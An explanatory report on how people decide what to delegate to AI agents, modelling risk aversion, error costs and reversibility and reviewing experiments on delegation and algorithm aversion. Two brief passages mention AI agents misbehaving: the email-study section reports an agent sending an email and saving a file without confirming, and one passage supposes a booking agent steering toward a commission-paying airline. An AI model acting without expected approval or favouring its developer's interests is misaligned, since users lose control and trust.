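# Human-AI hybrid teams and delegation decisions under risk aversion

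## What hybrid teams, delegation and risk aversion are

A human-AI hybrid team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system, each able to do all or part of a task, so someone has to decide which of them does the work. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study how people make that choice, how a dislike of risk affects it, and how the team's results compare with those of the person or the AI alone.

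A traveller needs to book a trip to a family wedding that is three weeks away. She can spend an evening comparing fares herself or delegate the task to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment service. The cheapest fare is non-refundable, so she loses the money if the agent picks the wrong Saturday or a connection too short to make. But she sometimes gets dates wrong herself, and the agent may find a fare she would have missed.

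She could do the whole booking alone. She could ask the agent for suggestions, then choose and pay. She could plan the itinerary herself and have the agent check it for mistakes. Or she could give the agent a budget and permission to pay, and find out from the confirmation e-mail what it bought.

### Delegation, advice and feedback

Delegation means letting another party decide or act without approving each result first. A traveller delegates when she lets an AI agent book her trip and waits for the confirmation e-mail. If she asks the agent for suggestions instead, she gets advice, which is AI output that a human sees and may accept, change or ignore before anything happens. If she writes her own itinerary and the agent checks it, she gets feedback. She still makes the final decision, as with advice, but she also made the initial plan.

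In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) included all of these arrangements in one experiment. They had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to different players. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help. An "Advisor" proposed a trade, which the player could veto. A "Coach" criticised the player's own proposal before it was sent. A "Delegate" made the offer on the player's behalf. The same language model powered all three, and players could ignore it on any turn and act on their own.

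Players liked the Advisor best, with 44% preferring it and 19% preferring the Delegate. Yet only access to the Delegate significantly raised the group's total gains from trade. The AI's proposals created more joint value than human proposals in every version of the game, but players with an Advisor or a Coach edited, overrode or ignored them and returned to the trades that people make unaided. The AI's ability was constant across the three versions, so the difference has to come from who made the final decision. Zhu and colleagues tested a single stylised game, with a model that already outperformed people at it, and they leave open whether the pattern holds in other settings.

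Some authors don't separate delegation from taking advice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts accepting an AI's proposed answer or a suggested line of code as delegation. Someone who reads the answer before accepting it has taken advice in the stricter sense, and results about such people may not apply to someone who sees the answer only after it has taken effect. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses a more demanding definition, which includes both allocating tasks and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear limits on each party's role. The wedding trip shows why one might list these separately. The traveller can quickly authorise the agent to spend her money, but she still bears the consequences if it books the wrong Saturday and she misses the wedding.

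She also gives up some say over how the agent does the job. "Find me something cheap for the wedding" leaves the agent to choose the airport, the length of the layover and the baggage allowance. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) treat this discretion as unavoidable when people delegate to agents that take instructions in ordinary language. They asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from users' expectations, and the failures participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are users' perceptions, not measured detection rates. If they are roughly right, though, checking the agent's work afterwards is weak protection, and checking the booking before payment is worth more because an error caught then costs nothing.

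A user can delegate nearly all of the work and keep the decision. On 12 November 2026 Travelport, Booked AI, Basis Theory and Mastercard announced a live transaction in which an AI agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user approved the specific booking and its price before payment, and Mastercard's system would have blocked any payment that did not match the approval. The agent's choice of flight was therefore still advice, and the user delegated the execution. The transaction was a demonstration and not yet a public service. United Airlines is more restrictive and lets outside AI agents find its flights but not book them, as Dundas reports in *United to AI Booking Bots* (2026).

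Many people seem to want something between advice and full delegation. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do, from travel booking to emotional support. In their written answers, respondents often favoured letting the AI do a large part of a task while a human stayed involved, supervised it or kept the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that a single scale from "manual" to "automatic" misses much of what people care about, and they separate who executes, who leads, how closely the human and AI collaborate, and who holds authority. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the answers show what people say they want rather than what they would do.

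Requiring a person's approval also protects their judgement less than it may seem to. Earlier work discussed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) indicates that AI suggestions can shift what people write and the opinions they express even when they keep the final say. For example, a traveller who picks from three flights chosen by an agent may never consider taking the train.

### Who does the delegating

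In the wedding example the human delegates to the AI, but an AI can also delegate to a human. Some designers build systems that abstain when their confidence is low and leave the decision to someone else. A booking agent does this on a small scale when it stops to ask which of two airports the traveller meant.

A third party can also assign the work. *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) uses the example of a car that either a human driver or an autonomous driving system can control. A supervising program, the "manager", puts one of them in charge until the car enters a situation that breaks one of the manager's constraints. The manager then reassesses the situation and makes a new assignment. An intervention is a moment when a supervisor reconsiders who is in control. People can also be supervisors. For example, a company's travel office could decide which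 trips employees book themselves and which ones go to an agent.

Who delegates matters for risk, because the traveller, the firm that built the agent and the travel office may each accept a different chance of a ruined trip. So "the team's" attitude to risk is ambiguous until we know whose attitude governs the choice.

### Risk aversion and what people confuse it with

Suppose someone offers a bet on a fair coin: heads pays 20, tails pays nothing. The expected value is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

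0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.

The variance measures how far the payoffs spread around that average. It is the average squared distance from the expected value:

0.5 × (20 − 10)² + 0.5 × (0 − 10)² = 100.

A sure payment of 10 has the same expected value as the coin flip but zero variance. A risk-averse person prefers the sure 10, and would even accept somewhat less to avoid the flip. If the person is indifferent between the flip and a sure payment of 8, then 8 is their certainty equivalent for the bet. The difference of 2 is the risk premium, the expected amount they are willing to give up to avoid the risk. A risk-neutral person has a certainty equivalent of 10, and someone who enjoys gambling has one above 10.

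The textbook explanation is that extra money adds less and less satisfaction. If outcomes of 0, 8 and 20 have satisfaction scores of 0, 5 and 10, the first 8 units add as much satisfaction as the next 12. The coin flip between 0 and 20 then has an average score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as a sure 8.

The declining value of money explains risk aversion well for large sums and badly for small ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if it leads a person to refuse an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, whatever their wealth, that person must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so when people avoid small gambles, the cause is probably something other than the declining value of money. For many travellers, risking the price of one flight is a small gamble.

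Loss aversion, the leading candidate, means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Ambiguity aversion means preferring known odds to unknown odds. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. People may also simply want to decide for themselves, and the control premium is the expected payoff they give up to do so.

Any of these could stop the traveller from letting the agent book, and her refusal alone would not show which, but her other choices would help. If she lets the agent buy a refundable ticket, the prospect of losing the fare probably held her back. If she changes her mind after seeing the agent's error rate, that suggests ambiguity was the reason. If she would also refuse a human travel agent with an excellent record, her objection has little to do with algorithms.

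*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "algorithm aversion" narrowly, to mean avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err. It also cites work in which participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents were demonstrably better than they were. If an experiment had offered only an AI agent, researchers could easily have mistaken that reluctance to delegate for algorithm aversion.

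"Risk-averse" has another meaning in software. In *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) train programs to cross a grid that contains "failure" squares, which end the attempt. In one of their examples, a program loses 20 points for standing one step from such a square, 10 points at two steps, and none from three steps on. The program learns to keep its distance, but it still maximises its average score, as a risk-neutral gambler would. Its caution comes entirely from the penalties that the designers chose, so it is a safety margin and not evidence about how people feel about gambles. Other authors use "risk aversion" loosely for the greater care that people take when more is at stake, which may come from the declining value of additional money, from loss aversion or from good sense.

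Risk aversion in the strict sense is a reason to delegate a task to an AI when the person's own performance is more erratic than the AI's. It therefore does not imply a preference for doing things oneself.

### How to tell whether a team is any good

Hybrid teams are compared with two standard baselines. The human-alone baseline is how well people do the same task without the AI, and the AI-alone baseline is how well the AI does it without people. Augmentation means that the team beats the human-alone baseline, and synergy means that it beats both.

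Imagine that the traveller books 80 trips out of 100 without a mistake, the agent manages 90, and the two together manage 86. This is augmentation without synergy, because the pair does better than the traveller alone but worse than the agent alone. The pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools results from 420 papers and finds that human-AI combinations on average beat humans alone but fell short of whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. An evaluation that omits the AI-alone baseline cannot detect such a shortfall.

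Both comparisons usually concern averages, but a risk-averse person also cares how bad each error is. If the team's 14 bad bookings all put the traveller in an aisle seat instead of a window seat, while one of the agent's 10 makes the traveller miss a wedding, the traveller might sensibly choose the team.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

When AI systems mostly answered questions, people had to decide how much weight to give the advice and then do the work themselves. Agents can now finish long tasks on their own. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

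A researcher who delegates a two-to-four-hour task therefore faces odds close to those of the coin. But success rates varied widely by task, with an estimated 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Delegating the monitoring is a good bet, but delegating the coding is a poor one unless a failed attempt is easy to spot and redo, as it often is with code. A mistaken booking on a non-refundable ticket is expensive to redo, so the traveller may need a higher success rate than the researcher.

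This report covers what people delegate to AI and what they keep, and how much of that choice comes from risk aversion rather than from motives that resemble it. It also covers whether the resulting team does better than the person or the AI would have done alone.

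## When a risk-averse person gains by delegating

A common argument holds that risk-averse people should keep work away from AI:

- An AI's results are riskier than the person's own.
- Risk-averse people pay to avoid risk.
- So risk-averse people keep control, even if the AI does somewhat better on average.

The conclusion follows only if the person is safer than the AI, which depends on the person, the AI and the task.

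### Whose results are riskier?

Risk-averse people are, by definition, willing to accept a lower expected payoff to reduce risk. This holds whether the risk comes from their own work or the AI's, so risk aversion can count for or against delegating.

The claim that the AI is riskier needs evidence, but theorists often assume it in their models. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model a project that a supervisor can either direct herself or leave to an autonomous agent. They assume that the human is reliable but expensive and the agent is cheap but error-prone, and they penalise volatility. In their simulations, permanent human control gave the lowest volatility and the best final quality at the highest operating cost, and permanent AI control gave the reverse. These results follow from the assumptions, so they don't show whether a particular agent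 is riskier than the person it would replace.

Other models treat the human alternative as safe. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an AI's error varies from task to task, and a user should delegate only the tasks on which the error is below a threshold. A cautious user who is unsure of the error uses a pessimistic estimate and delegates fewer tasks. But the model fixes the value of not using the AI at zero, so caution can only reduce delegation. If the user were equally pessimistic about her own error rate, she might delegate more.

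*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) contains a theorem that rising uncertainty should never increase the authority an organisation gives to an AI's recommendations. This is reasonable if nothing else changes. However, someone choosing between herself and an AI has to compare two uncertain performers, and she can't use the theorem to determine which is riskier.

Aumann and Serrano distinguish how risky a gamble is from how averse a person is to risk. The usual argument conflates the two, because its premise is about the person's tastes and its conclusion is about which performer she should choose.

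Finding out whether the traveller or the agent is riskier would require repeated results from both on the same kind of task. Error rates alone are enough only in simple cases. Suppose a booking is either right or wrong, every wrong booking costs the same, and the traveller's time has no monetary value. Then anyone who prefers more money to less should choose whoever makes fewer errors, whatever their attitude to risk. Risk aversion can change the choice only when the results differ in other ways, such as when the agent usually finds cheaper fares but occasionally makes a much more expensive mistake.

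### A model of the choice

The standard measure of risk aversion comes from John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow. Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (1964) starts from a utility function u, where u(w) is the satisfaction a person gets from wealth w. The slope u′(w) is the value of a little more money, and u″(w) is the rate at which that value changes as wealth grows. The coefficient of absolute risk aversion is −u″(w)/u′(w), which is larger when the value of extra money falls faster. For a small gamble with an average payoff of zero, the risk premium is approximately half this coefficient times the variance.

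The approximation becomes exact under two assumptions. One is exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−ax), for which the coefficient equals the same number a at every level of wealth. The other is that payoffs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a normal payoff X with mean m and variance v, the average of e^(−aX) is e^(−am + a²v/2). The certainty equivalent C must give the same satisfaction as the gamble, so e^(−aC) equals that average. Taking logarithms and dividing by −a gives

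certainty equivalent = mean − (a/2) × variance.

Suppose that a person doing a job herself earns 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the variance is 900. A volatile AI earns 104 on average with a standard deviation of 40, and hence a variance of 1,600. She should delegate if

104 − 800a > 100 − 450a,

which means that a must be below 4/350, or about 0.0114. Someone more risk-averse than this should do the job herself and give up the extra 4 on average. This is the case that the usual argument describes.

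Suppose a steady AI replaces the volatile one. It earns 98 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so its certainty equivalent is 98 − 50a. This is higher than the human's when a is above 0.005. Someone that risk-averse gains by delegating, even though the AI earns less than she does on average, while a risk-neutral person does better keeping the job.

| Risk aversion (a) | Human: mean 100, s.d. 30 | Volatile AI: mean 104, s.d. 40 | Steady AI: mean 98, s.d. 10 |
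|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 104 | 98 |
| 0.005 | 97.75 | 100 | 97.75 |
| 0.01 | 95.5 | 96 | 97.5 |
| 0.02 | 91 | 88 | 97 |

These figures leave out the effort of doing the job. If the job takes an evening that the person values at 5, her own mean falls to 95, and she should delegate to the volatile AI whenever a is below about 0.0257, more than twice the earlier limit. Saving a fairly small amount of effort can therefore outweigh a good deal of risk aversion.

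The estimate of the AI's mean outcome should also account for differences between its goals and the user's. A booking agent might slightly favour an airline that pays its developer a commission, and still find better fares than the traveller would because it compares far more of them. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating particular kinds of problem can be rational even when the AI's goals differ moderately from the user's, provided the AI makes up for the difference with greater accuracy or a wider range of options.

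A more serious weakness is that the formula measures risk only by variance. Another AI might have a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of 10, earning 98.3 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and losing 218 in the remaining one. For a person with a = 0.02, the formula still gives a certainty equivalent of 97. Calculating it directly from the exponential utility function gives about 76, far below the 91 she gets from doing the job herself. She would also have trouble discovering the problem, since a trial of 100 jobs has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. Standard deviation is therefore a poor guide to whether a risk-averse person should use an agent that rarely fails but causes very large losses when it does.

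### Splitting the work

A company's travel office has hundreds of trips to book, so it can split them between humans and an AI. Suppose the head of the office has a = 0.02 and can use the volatile AI. In the table, human work is worth 91 to her and AI work is worth 88, but she does better by using both than by using humans alone.

Let w be the share of the work that goes to the AI, and suppose that each party's payoff shrinks in proportion to its share. If the two payoffs are independent, then

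mean = 100 + 4w

variance = 900(1 − w)² + 1,600w².

Her certainty equivalent is the mean minus 0.01 times the variance. It is highest at w = 0.44, where its slope, 4 + 18(1 − w) − 32w, equals zero. Handing over 44% of the work gives a mean of 101.76 and a variance of 592, so the certainty equivalent is 95.84, almost 5 more than she gets from human work alone.

She gains by using the AI, even though she likes it less than the human, because variance depends on the square of each share. Moving the first 1% of the work to the AI cuts the human's part of the variance by about 18 and adds only 0.16 to the AI's part. Investors hold several assets for the same reason. *Risk and choice* lists Paul Samuelson's work on the benefits of diversification among the classics of the field.

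A risk-neutral head of the office would have no reason to split the work and would give the AI everything, because 104 is more than 100. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds the same all-or-nothing pattern in a model where the worker's payoff is linear in the share delegated. The paper gets partial delegation by adding a nonlinear penalty for fitting AI into only part of a task. So when someone splits work between a person and an AI, the reason may be risk aversion, but it may also be the practical difficulty of handing over the rest.

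The gain from splitting also depends on the human and the AI failing at different times. Their errors will tend to coincide if they rely on the same wrong information, such as an invitation that gives the wrong date for the wedding. A correlation of 0 means that one party's result has no linear relation to the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall in lockstep. A positive correlation ρ adds 2,400ρw(1 − w) to the variance, with these results:

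| Correlation between human and AI payoffs | Best share for the AI | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 95.84 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 92.92 |
| 0.8 | 24% | 91.34 |
| 0.92 or more | 0% | 91.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the gain over human work alone drops from 4.84 to 1.92. An office that wants the full benefit should therefore not have its staff start from the agent's suggestions, since this would probably make their mistakes more like the agent's.

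One agent's errors may also come in clusters. If an agent makes 100 bookings a month with a 10% chance of error on each, it will make 10 errors on average. The standard deviation is 3 if the errors are independent, but almost 14 if any two of them have a correlation of 0.2. In the second case, a third of the agent's bookings will be wrong in some months. The error rate is 10% in both cases, so the office can't detect this risk from the error rate alone.

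Yan and colleagues give some evidence that agents' errors cluster. They analysed records of coding agents at work. In 78 sessions held out for testing, which contained 52 errors, models that used the history of earlier errors predicted later ones better than models that did not. The same was true in a second dataset of 950 task runs, with 270 failures in about 9,000 decisions. One explanation is that errors cause further errors. For example, an agent that misreads a failing test edits the wrong file, and the output of that edit then misleads it again. Another explanation is that some sessions are harder than others. The office's losses would come in clusters either way, but only the first explanation suggests that catching an error early would prevent later ones. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the labels that mark what counts as an error are provisional.

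### Why expensive errors make risk-neutral people cautious

People often describe someone as risk-averse because she won't delegate when a mistake would be expensive. But a risk-neutral person would also become more selective as errors become more expensive. She compares the expected cost of using the AI with the expected cost of human work, and delegates if

AI error rate × cost of an error < human error rate × cost of an error + cost of human work.

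Dividing by the cost of an error gives the highest AI error rate that she should accept:

human error rate + (cost of human work / cost of an error).

Suppose the human makes errors 2% of the time and her work costs 5. If an error costs 100, a risk-neutral person should delegate to an AI with an error rate of up to 7%. If an error costs 1,000, the limit falls to 2.5%. Even a risk-neutral person should therefore give an AI with a 4% error rate the task where an error costs 100, but not the one where it costs 1,000.

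The idea behind this rule goes back to Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which deals with systems that sort patterns into categories and can "reject" a case when they are unsure. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the cost-based version of Chow's rule, in which the system should abstain when the expected cost of its error on a case exceeds a fixed cost of rejecting it. In the example, rejecting a case means giving it to the human, which costs 5 for her work plus the expected cost of her errors. With a 2% chance of error and a cost of 1,000 per error, the total is 5 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 25. This is 2.5% of 1,000, so the system should hand over a case when its own chance of error exceeds 2.5%.

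Chow's rule applies to each case separately. An AI with an average error rate of 4% could still be the right choice for booking an expensive simple return flight if its error rate on such flights were 1%. The rule is guaranteed to be optimal only if the estimated chance of error in each case is correct.

If the AI's errors cost the same as the human's, the limit never falls below the human's own error rate, however expensive errors become. High stakes are then a reason to delegate if the AI makes errors 1.5% of the time and the human 2%. But the AI's errors may cost more because they are harder to notice. If they cost 2,000 each while the human's still cost 1,000, the limit falls to 25/2,000, or 1.25%, and the human should keep the job.

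Adding risk aversion to the example lowers the limit only slightly. For a person with exponential utility and a = 0.001, who would refuse an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110, the limit is about 6.8% instead of 7% when errors cost 100, and 2.3% instead of 2.5% when they cost 1,000. So if people delegate less as errors get more expensive, most of the change could come from comparing expected costs. To detect risk aversion, a researcher would have to know the error rates and costs well enough to calculate the risk-neutral limit, and then show that people's actual limits are lower.

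### Rabin's objection

The model so far rests on the declining value of money, which, according to one objection, can't explain caution over small gambles. Rabin (2000) gives the reasoning in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If the declining value of money is the reason, the next $11 must be worth no more to her than the last $10, so each dollar she could win is worth on average at most 10/11 of each dollar she could lose. If she would still refuse the bet when she was $21 richer, the value of a dollar must fall by the same fraction again. After 43 such steps she is about $900 richer, and an extra dollar is worth less than 2% of what it was at the start. Nobody's valuation of money falls that fast, and such a steep decline leads to absurd predictions about larger bets.

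The objection applies to the delegation examples too. If their payoffs are in dollars, a person with a = 0.02 would refuse an even chance of losing $35 or gaining a billion. At a = 0.005, where the steady AI starts to look attractive, she would refuse an even chance of losing $139, whatever the possible gain. The examples are more believable if each unit stands for $1,000, so that the job is worth about $100,000. The comparison between human and AI works the same way in any unit, but a realistic person will be this sensitive to variance only when a lot of money is involved.

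A risk-averse person should be close to risk-neutral about small jobs. Someone with risk aversion of a = 0.00001 per dollar would refuse an even chance of losing $70,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Yet if delegating a task adds a standard deviation of $5 to an otherwise certain payoff, her risk premium is only about a hundredth of a cent. On this account, a traveller who could let an agent book a cheap flight should choose whichever option has the better average payoff after counting her time.

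James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj (2001) defend expected utility theory against Rabin in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*. They point out that his argument assumes that people care about their final wealth, but the theory also allows them to care about the income from each decision, counted from zero. They construct a utility function for income that is curved between a loss of $100 and a gain of $100 and straight beyond those points. A person with this function refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, but sensibly accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,700.

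The defence succeeds logically, but it means that a person measures gains and losses afresh at each decision, so she may choose differently between the same two levels of final wealth depending on her starting point. The simplest version also implies that her wealth has no effect on how much she invests in risky assets, which Cox and Sadiraj find implausible. They propose another model in which income and initial wealth both matter but are not added together.

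Another reply questions whether people refuse small bets at every level of wealth. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) gave 590 students 28 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with a slightly higher average payoff. The sure amount was between $15 and $30 in half the choices and between $120 and $135 in the other half. Many of the possible gains and losses relative to the sure amount were the same in both halves. The estimated chance of choosing the sure amount fell from 68% at $15 to 33% at $135. The students were cautious only when the sure amount was small, so Rabin's absurd predictions don't follow for them. Harrison and colleagues don't claim that this holds for other groups.

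The students' total wealth doesn't easily explain this result, however. An extra $120 makes little difference to most people's lifetime wealth, yet it was enough to turn caution into a preference for the gamble. It seems more likely that students compared each gamble with the sure amount beside it, and that losing $8 out of $15 looked worse than losing $8 out of $135.

In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) give a different reason to think that people judge small gambles in isolation. Most people already face much larger risks, such as to their savings. Adding a small favourable gamble to a large independent risk can raise the chance of ending up above any given level of wealth. When it does, anyone who prefers more money to less should accept the gamble. A background risk with a standard deviation of $200 is enough to produce this effect for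 an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, if large losses are somewhat more likely than under a normal distribution. For comparison, $100,000 in a stock index fund has a daily standard deviation of about $1,000.

This result also holds for loss-averse people, as long as they consider the gamble together with their other risks, so someone who refuses it is probably considering it alone. The same habit could lead a person to refuse to let an agent handle one small purchase because it might go wrong, and to refuse again the next day, even though she would happily accept the combined result of a hundred such purchases. Rabin gives a similar example with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. Many people would refuse to play once, but a hundred independent plays have an average gain of $5,000 and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money.

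### What small payments can show

Many laboratory studies of delegation pay participants a few dollars and measure their risk aversion with a set of lotteries. Holt and Laury popularized one such set in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, where they found risk-averse choices even when payoffs were below $5. If Rabin is right, the declining value of each extra dollar can't explain those choices, which may instead reflect loss aversion or the habit of judging each gamble alone. If Cox and Sadiraj are right, the choices may show how a person values small amounts of income, but her utility function could have a different shape for large amounts. Either way, a researcher can't use a value of a estimated from $5 lotteries to predict whether someone will let an AI manage her pension.

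A lottery measure may still help predict who delegates in the same laboratory, because the two choices involve similar sums. If participants who choose safe lotteries also avoid the AI, they may well have a general dislike of small gambles. But the researcher should check that they thought the AI was the riskier option. If they expected its results to vary less than their own, that dislike should have made them delegate more.

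Some experimenters try to remove the effect of risk attitudes by paying participants in chances to win a fixed prize. Under expected utility theory, a 10% chance of winning $100 is worth twice as much as a 5% chance, however much a person dislikes risk. Rabin points out that if people follow the theory, they are already almost risk-neutral over such small sums, so the procedure is unnecessary. If they don't, we have little reason to expect the procedure to work.

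Measuring risk aversion at large stakes requires real payments. Holt and Laury's participants became much more risk-averse when the experimenters multiplied real payoffs by 20 or more, but not when they multiplied hypothetical ones. Critics noted that the high payoffs always came after the low ones, so the order of the tasks may have caused part of the increase. A study of delegation could avoid this problem by randomly assigning participants to low or high real stakes. It could also tell participants the average and spread of their own results and the AI's, and include some cases in which the AI's results vary less than theirs.

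## How stakes and reversibility change what people hand over

In 2019 the computer scientists Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan proposed that four factors shape people's willingness to give a task to an AI: their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, the risk involved and their trust in the AI. They found that people generally wanted an AI to assist them rather than take full control. Trust correlated more strongly than risk or the other two factors with how much people would delegate.

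People may refuse to delegate because they are risk averse, because an error would have serious consequences, or because they distrust the AI on that task. These reasons are hard to separate in practice, and most studies of delegation don't record how often people expected the AI to fail or what they would have lost if it did.

### What people say they would delegate

Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults, asking each about nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Respondents rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Respondents would hand over the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%.

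The areas differ in more than their stakes, so caution about stakes may not fully explain the ranking. People may want a human to comfort them because they value sympathy, whatever an AI's error rate. Some people are evidently willing to delegate even when the stakes are high. In personal finance, where mistakes can be expensive, 17% would hand over everything and 19% nothing, both above the overall average.

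Wheeler and colleagues also estimated which factors predicted a wish for more automation, holding the others constant. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, predicted a wish for almost half a point more automation. Expected savings and earlier use of AI for the same task also predicted a wish for more, while a fear that life would become less fulfilling predicted a wish for less. Two questions came close to measuring stakes: how much the task affected the respondent's long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected people they cared about. Neither predicted how much automation respondents wanted.

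This is weaker evidence against the importance of stakes than it seems. If people trust an AI less because a task is important, then holding trust constant removes part of the effect of importance. The model also adjusts for the area of life, so it leaves out the large difference between travel and mental health. A strong correlation between trust and delegation is also unsurprising, because asking people how much they trust an AI to do a task is close to asking how much of it they would let the AI do.

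Many respondents wanted a mix of AI work and human control, which Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy". One respondent, for example, wanted an AI to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Yet only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for a right to review, approve or override. About 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, and some asked for both. Perhaps few people asked for a veto because they assume they have one until an agent acts without their approval.

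### Regret over a sent email

An agent did act without one in an experiment by Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?* They had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands, edit files and send messages. All the students knew chatbots, but none had used an agent with such a wide range of powers. They completed five tasks and rated each one from 1 to 5:

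| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers classed the submission check as the task with the highest stakes, but students trusted the agent with it about as much as with finding a deadline. The email stood out because all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user finds the work acceptable but regrets that the agent went ahead. It also occurred with the schedule, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved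 a file without telling them.

The students had been instructed to have the email sent, so the agent did not disobey anyone. One student acknowledged telling it to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for a review. People may therefore give an instruction without meaning it as final approval, and designers who treat the two as equivalent will leave some users unhappy.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that irreversibility and visibility to outsiders matter more than stakes alone, but say their design can't isolate the cause. A simpler difference between the two tasks is that the student delegated the email but only got advice about the file. In the submission check, the agent named a file and the student still had to decide whether to submit it, so there was little reason to demand approval as well. The email also had the lowest rating for success, which could account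 for some of the lost trust.

A student doesn't have to be risk-averse to want a preview, either. Suppose reading a draft takes a minute, and one email in 20 contains a mistake that the student would catch and that would otherwise take an hour to fix. Each minute of reading then saves three minutes on average, so a risk-neutral student would want to read the drafts too.

Reversibility matters to a risk-neutral person because it changes the cost of an error. Suppose a wrong flight costs the traveller 400 if she can't cancel it. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, she has a 90% chance of noticing the mistake in time, and cancelling takes effort that she values at 10. The expected cost of an error is then

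0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 400 = 49.

Under the error-cost rule in the previous section, she should accept a much higher error rate from the agent for the refundable ticket. The benefit depends on her spotting the mistake in time. If she has only a 20% chance of doing so, the expected cost is 322, and the right to cancel is worth much less.

### When errors have grave consequences

In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023), Ibrahim Filiz and his colleagues had 143 German students each play a businessperson who had to assign a service to either an algorithm or human experts. The algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. To settle the outcome, students drew from a pack of ten cards, with seven winning cards for the algorithm and six for the experts. Whichever they chose, they earned €4 if the service succeeded and nothing extra if it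 failed, so neither risk aversion nor a sensible response to serious errors could easily explain a refusal to use the algorithm.

Only the story varied. Each student saw one of six services and rated how serious its consequences were from 0 to 10 before choosing:

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.42 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% |
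| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

For the three services with the highest stakes, 51% chose the algorithm, compared with 71% for the other three. Filiz and colleagues had expected people to think harder about serious decisions and therefore choose the algorithm more often.

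Risk aversion can't explain the result, because both options paid either €4 or nothing and the algorithm had the better chance of paying €4. Higher stakes can't rationally explain it either, because more serious errors strengthen the case for whoever makes fewer of them. The doctors had a 40% chance of failing and the algorithm 30%, so a student could justify choosing the doctors for the patients' sake only by considering the algorithm's failures more than a third worse than the doctors'. The students also couldn't have been protecting their own control, a motive covered in a later section, since both options meant handing the service to someone or something else.

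Students may still have trusted the program less, doubting that it could read scans that well even though they could see the cards that determined their pay. They may also have felt that some decisions belong to people, or worried about blame. The experiment can't distinguish among these motives. But because it fixed both the error rates and the payoffs, it is the only study in this section that can separate them from risk aversion and from a rational response to error costs.

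The effect may be fragile, though. Each service had only 22 to 25 students, and choosing the experts cost a student €0.40 on average, so a mild scruple could have been enough to make them do it. The grave consequences were also imaginary. Filiz and colleagues cite two earlier studies that used hypothetical scenarios and didn't pay for performance. One found that the context changed people's dislike of algorithms, and the other found that the size of the consequences made no difference.

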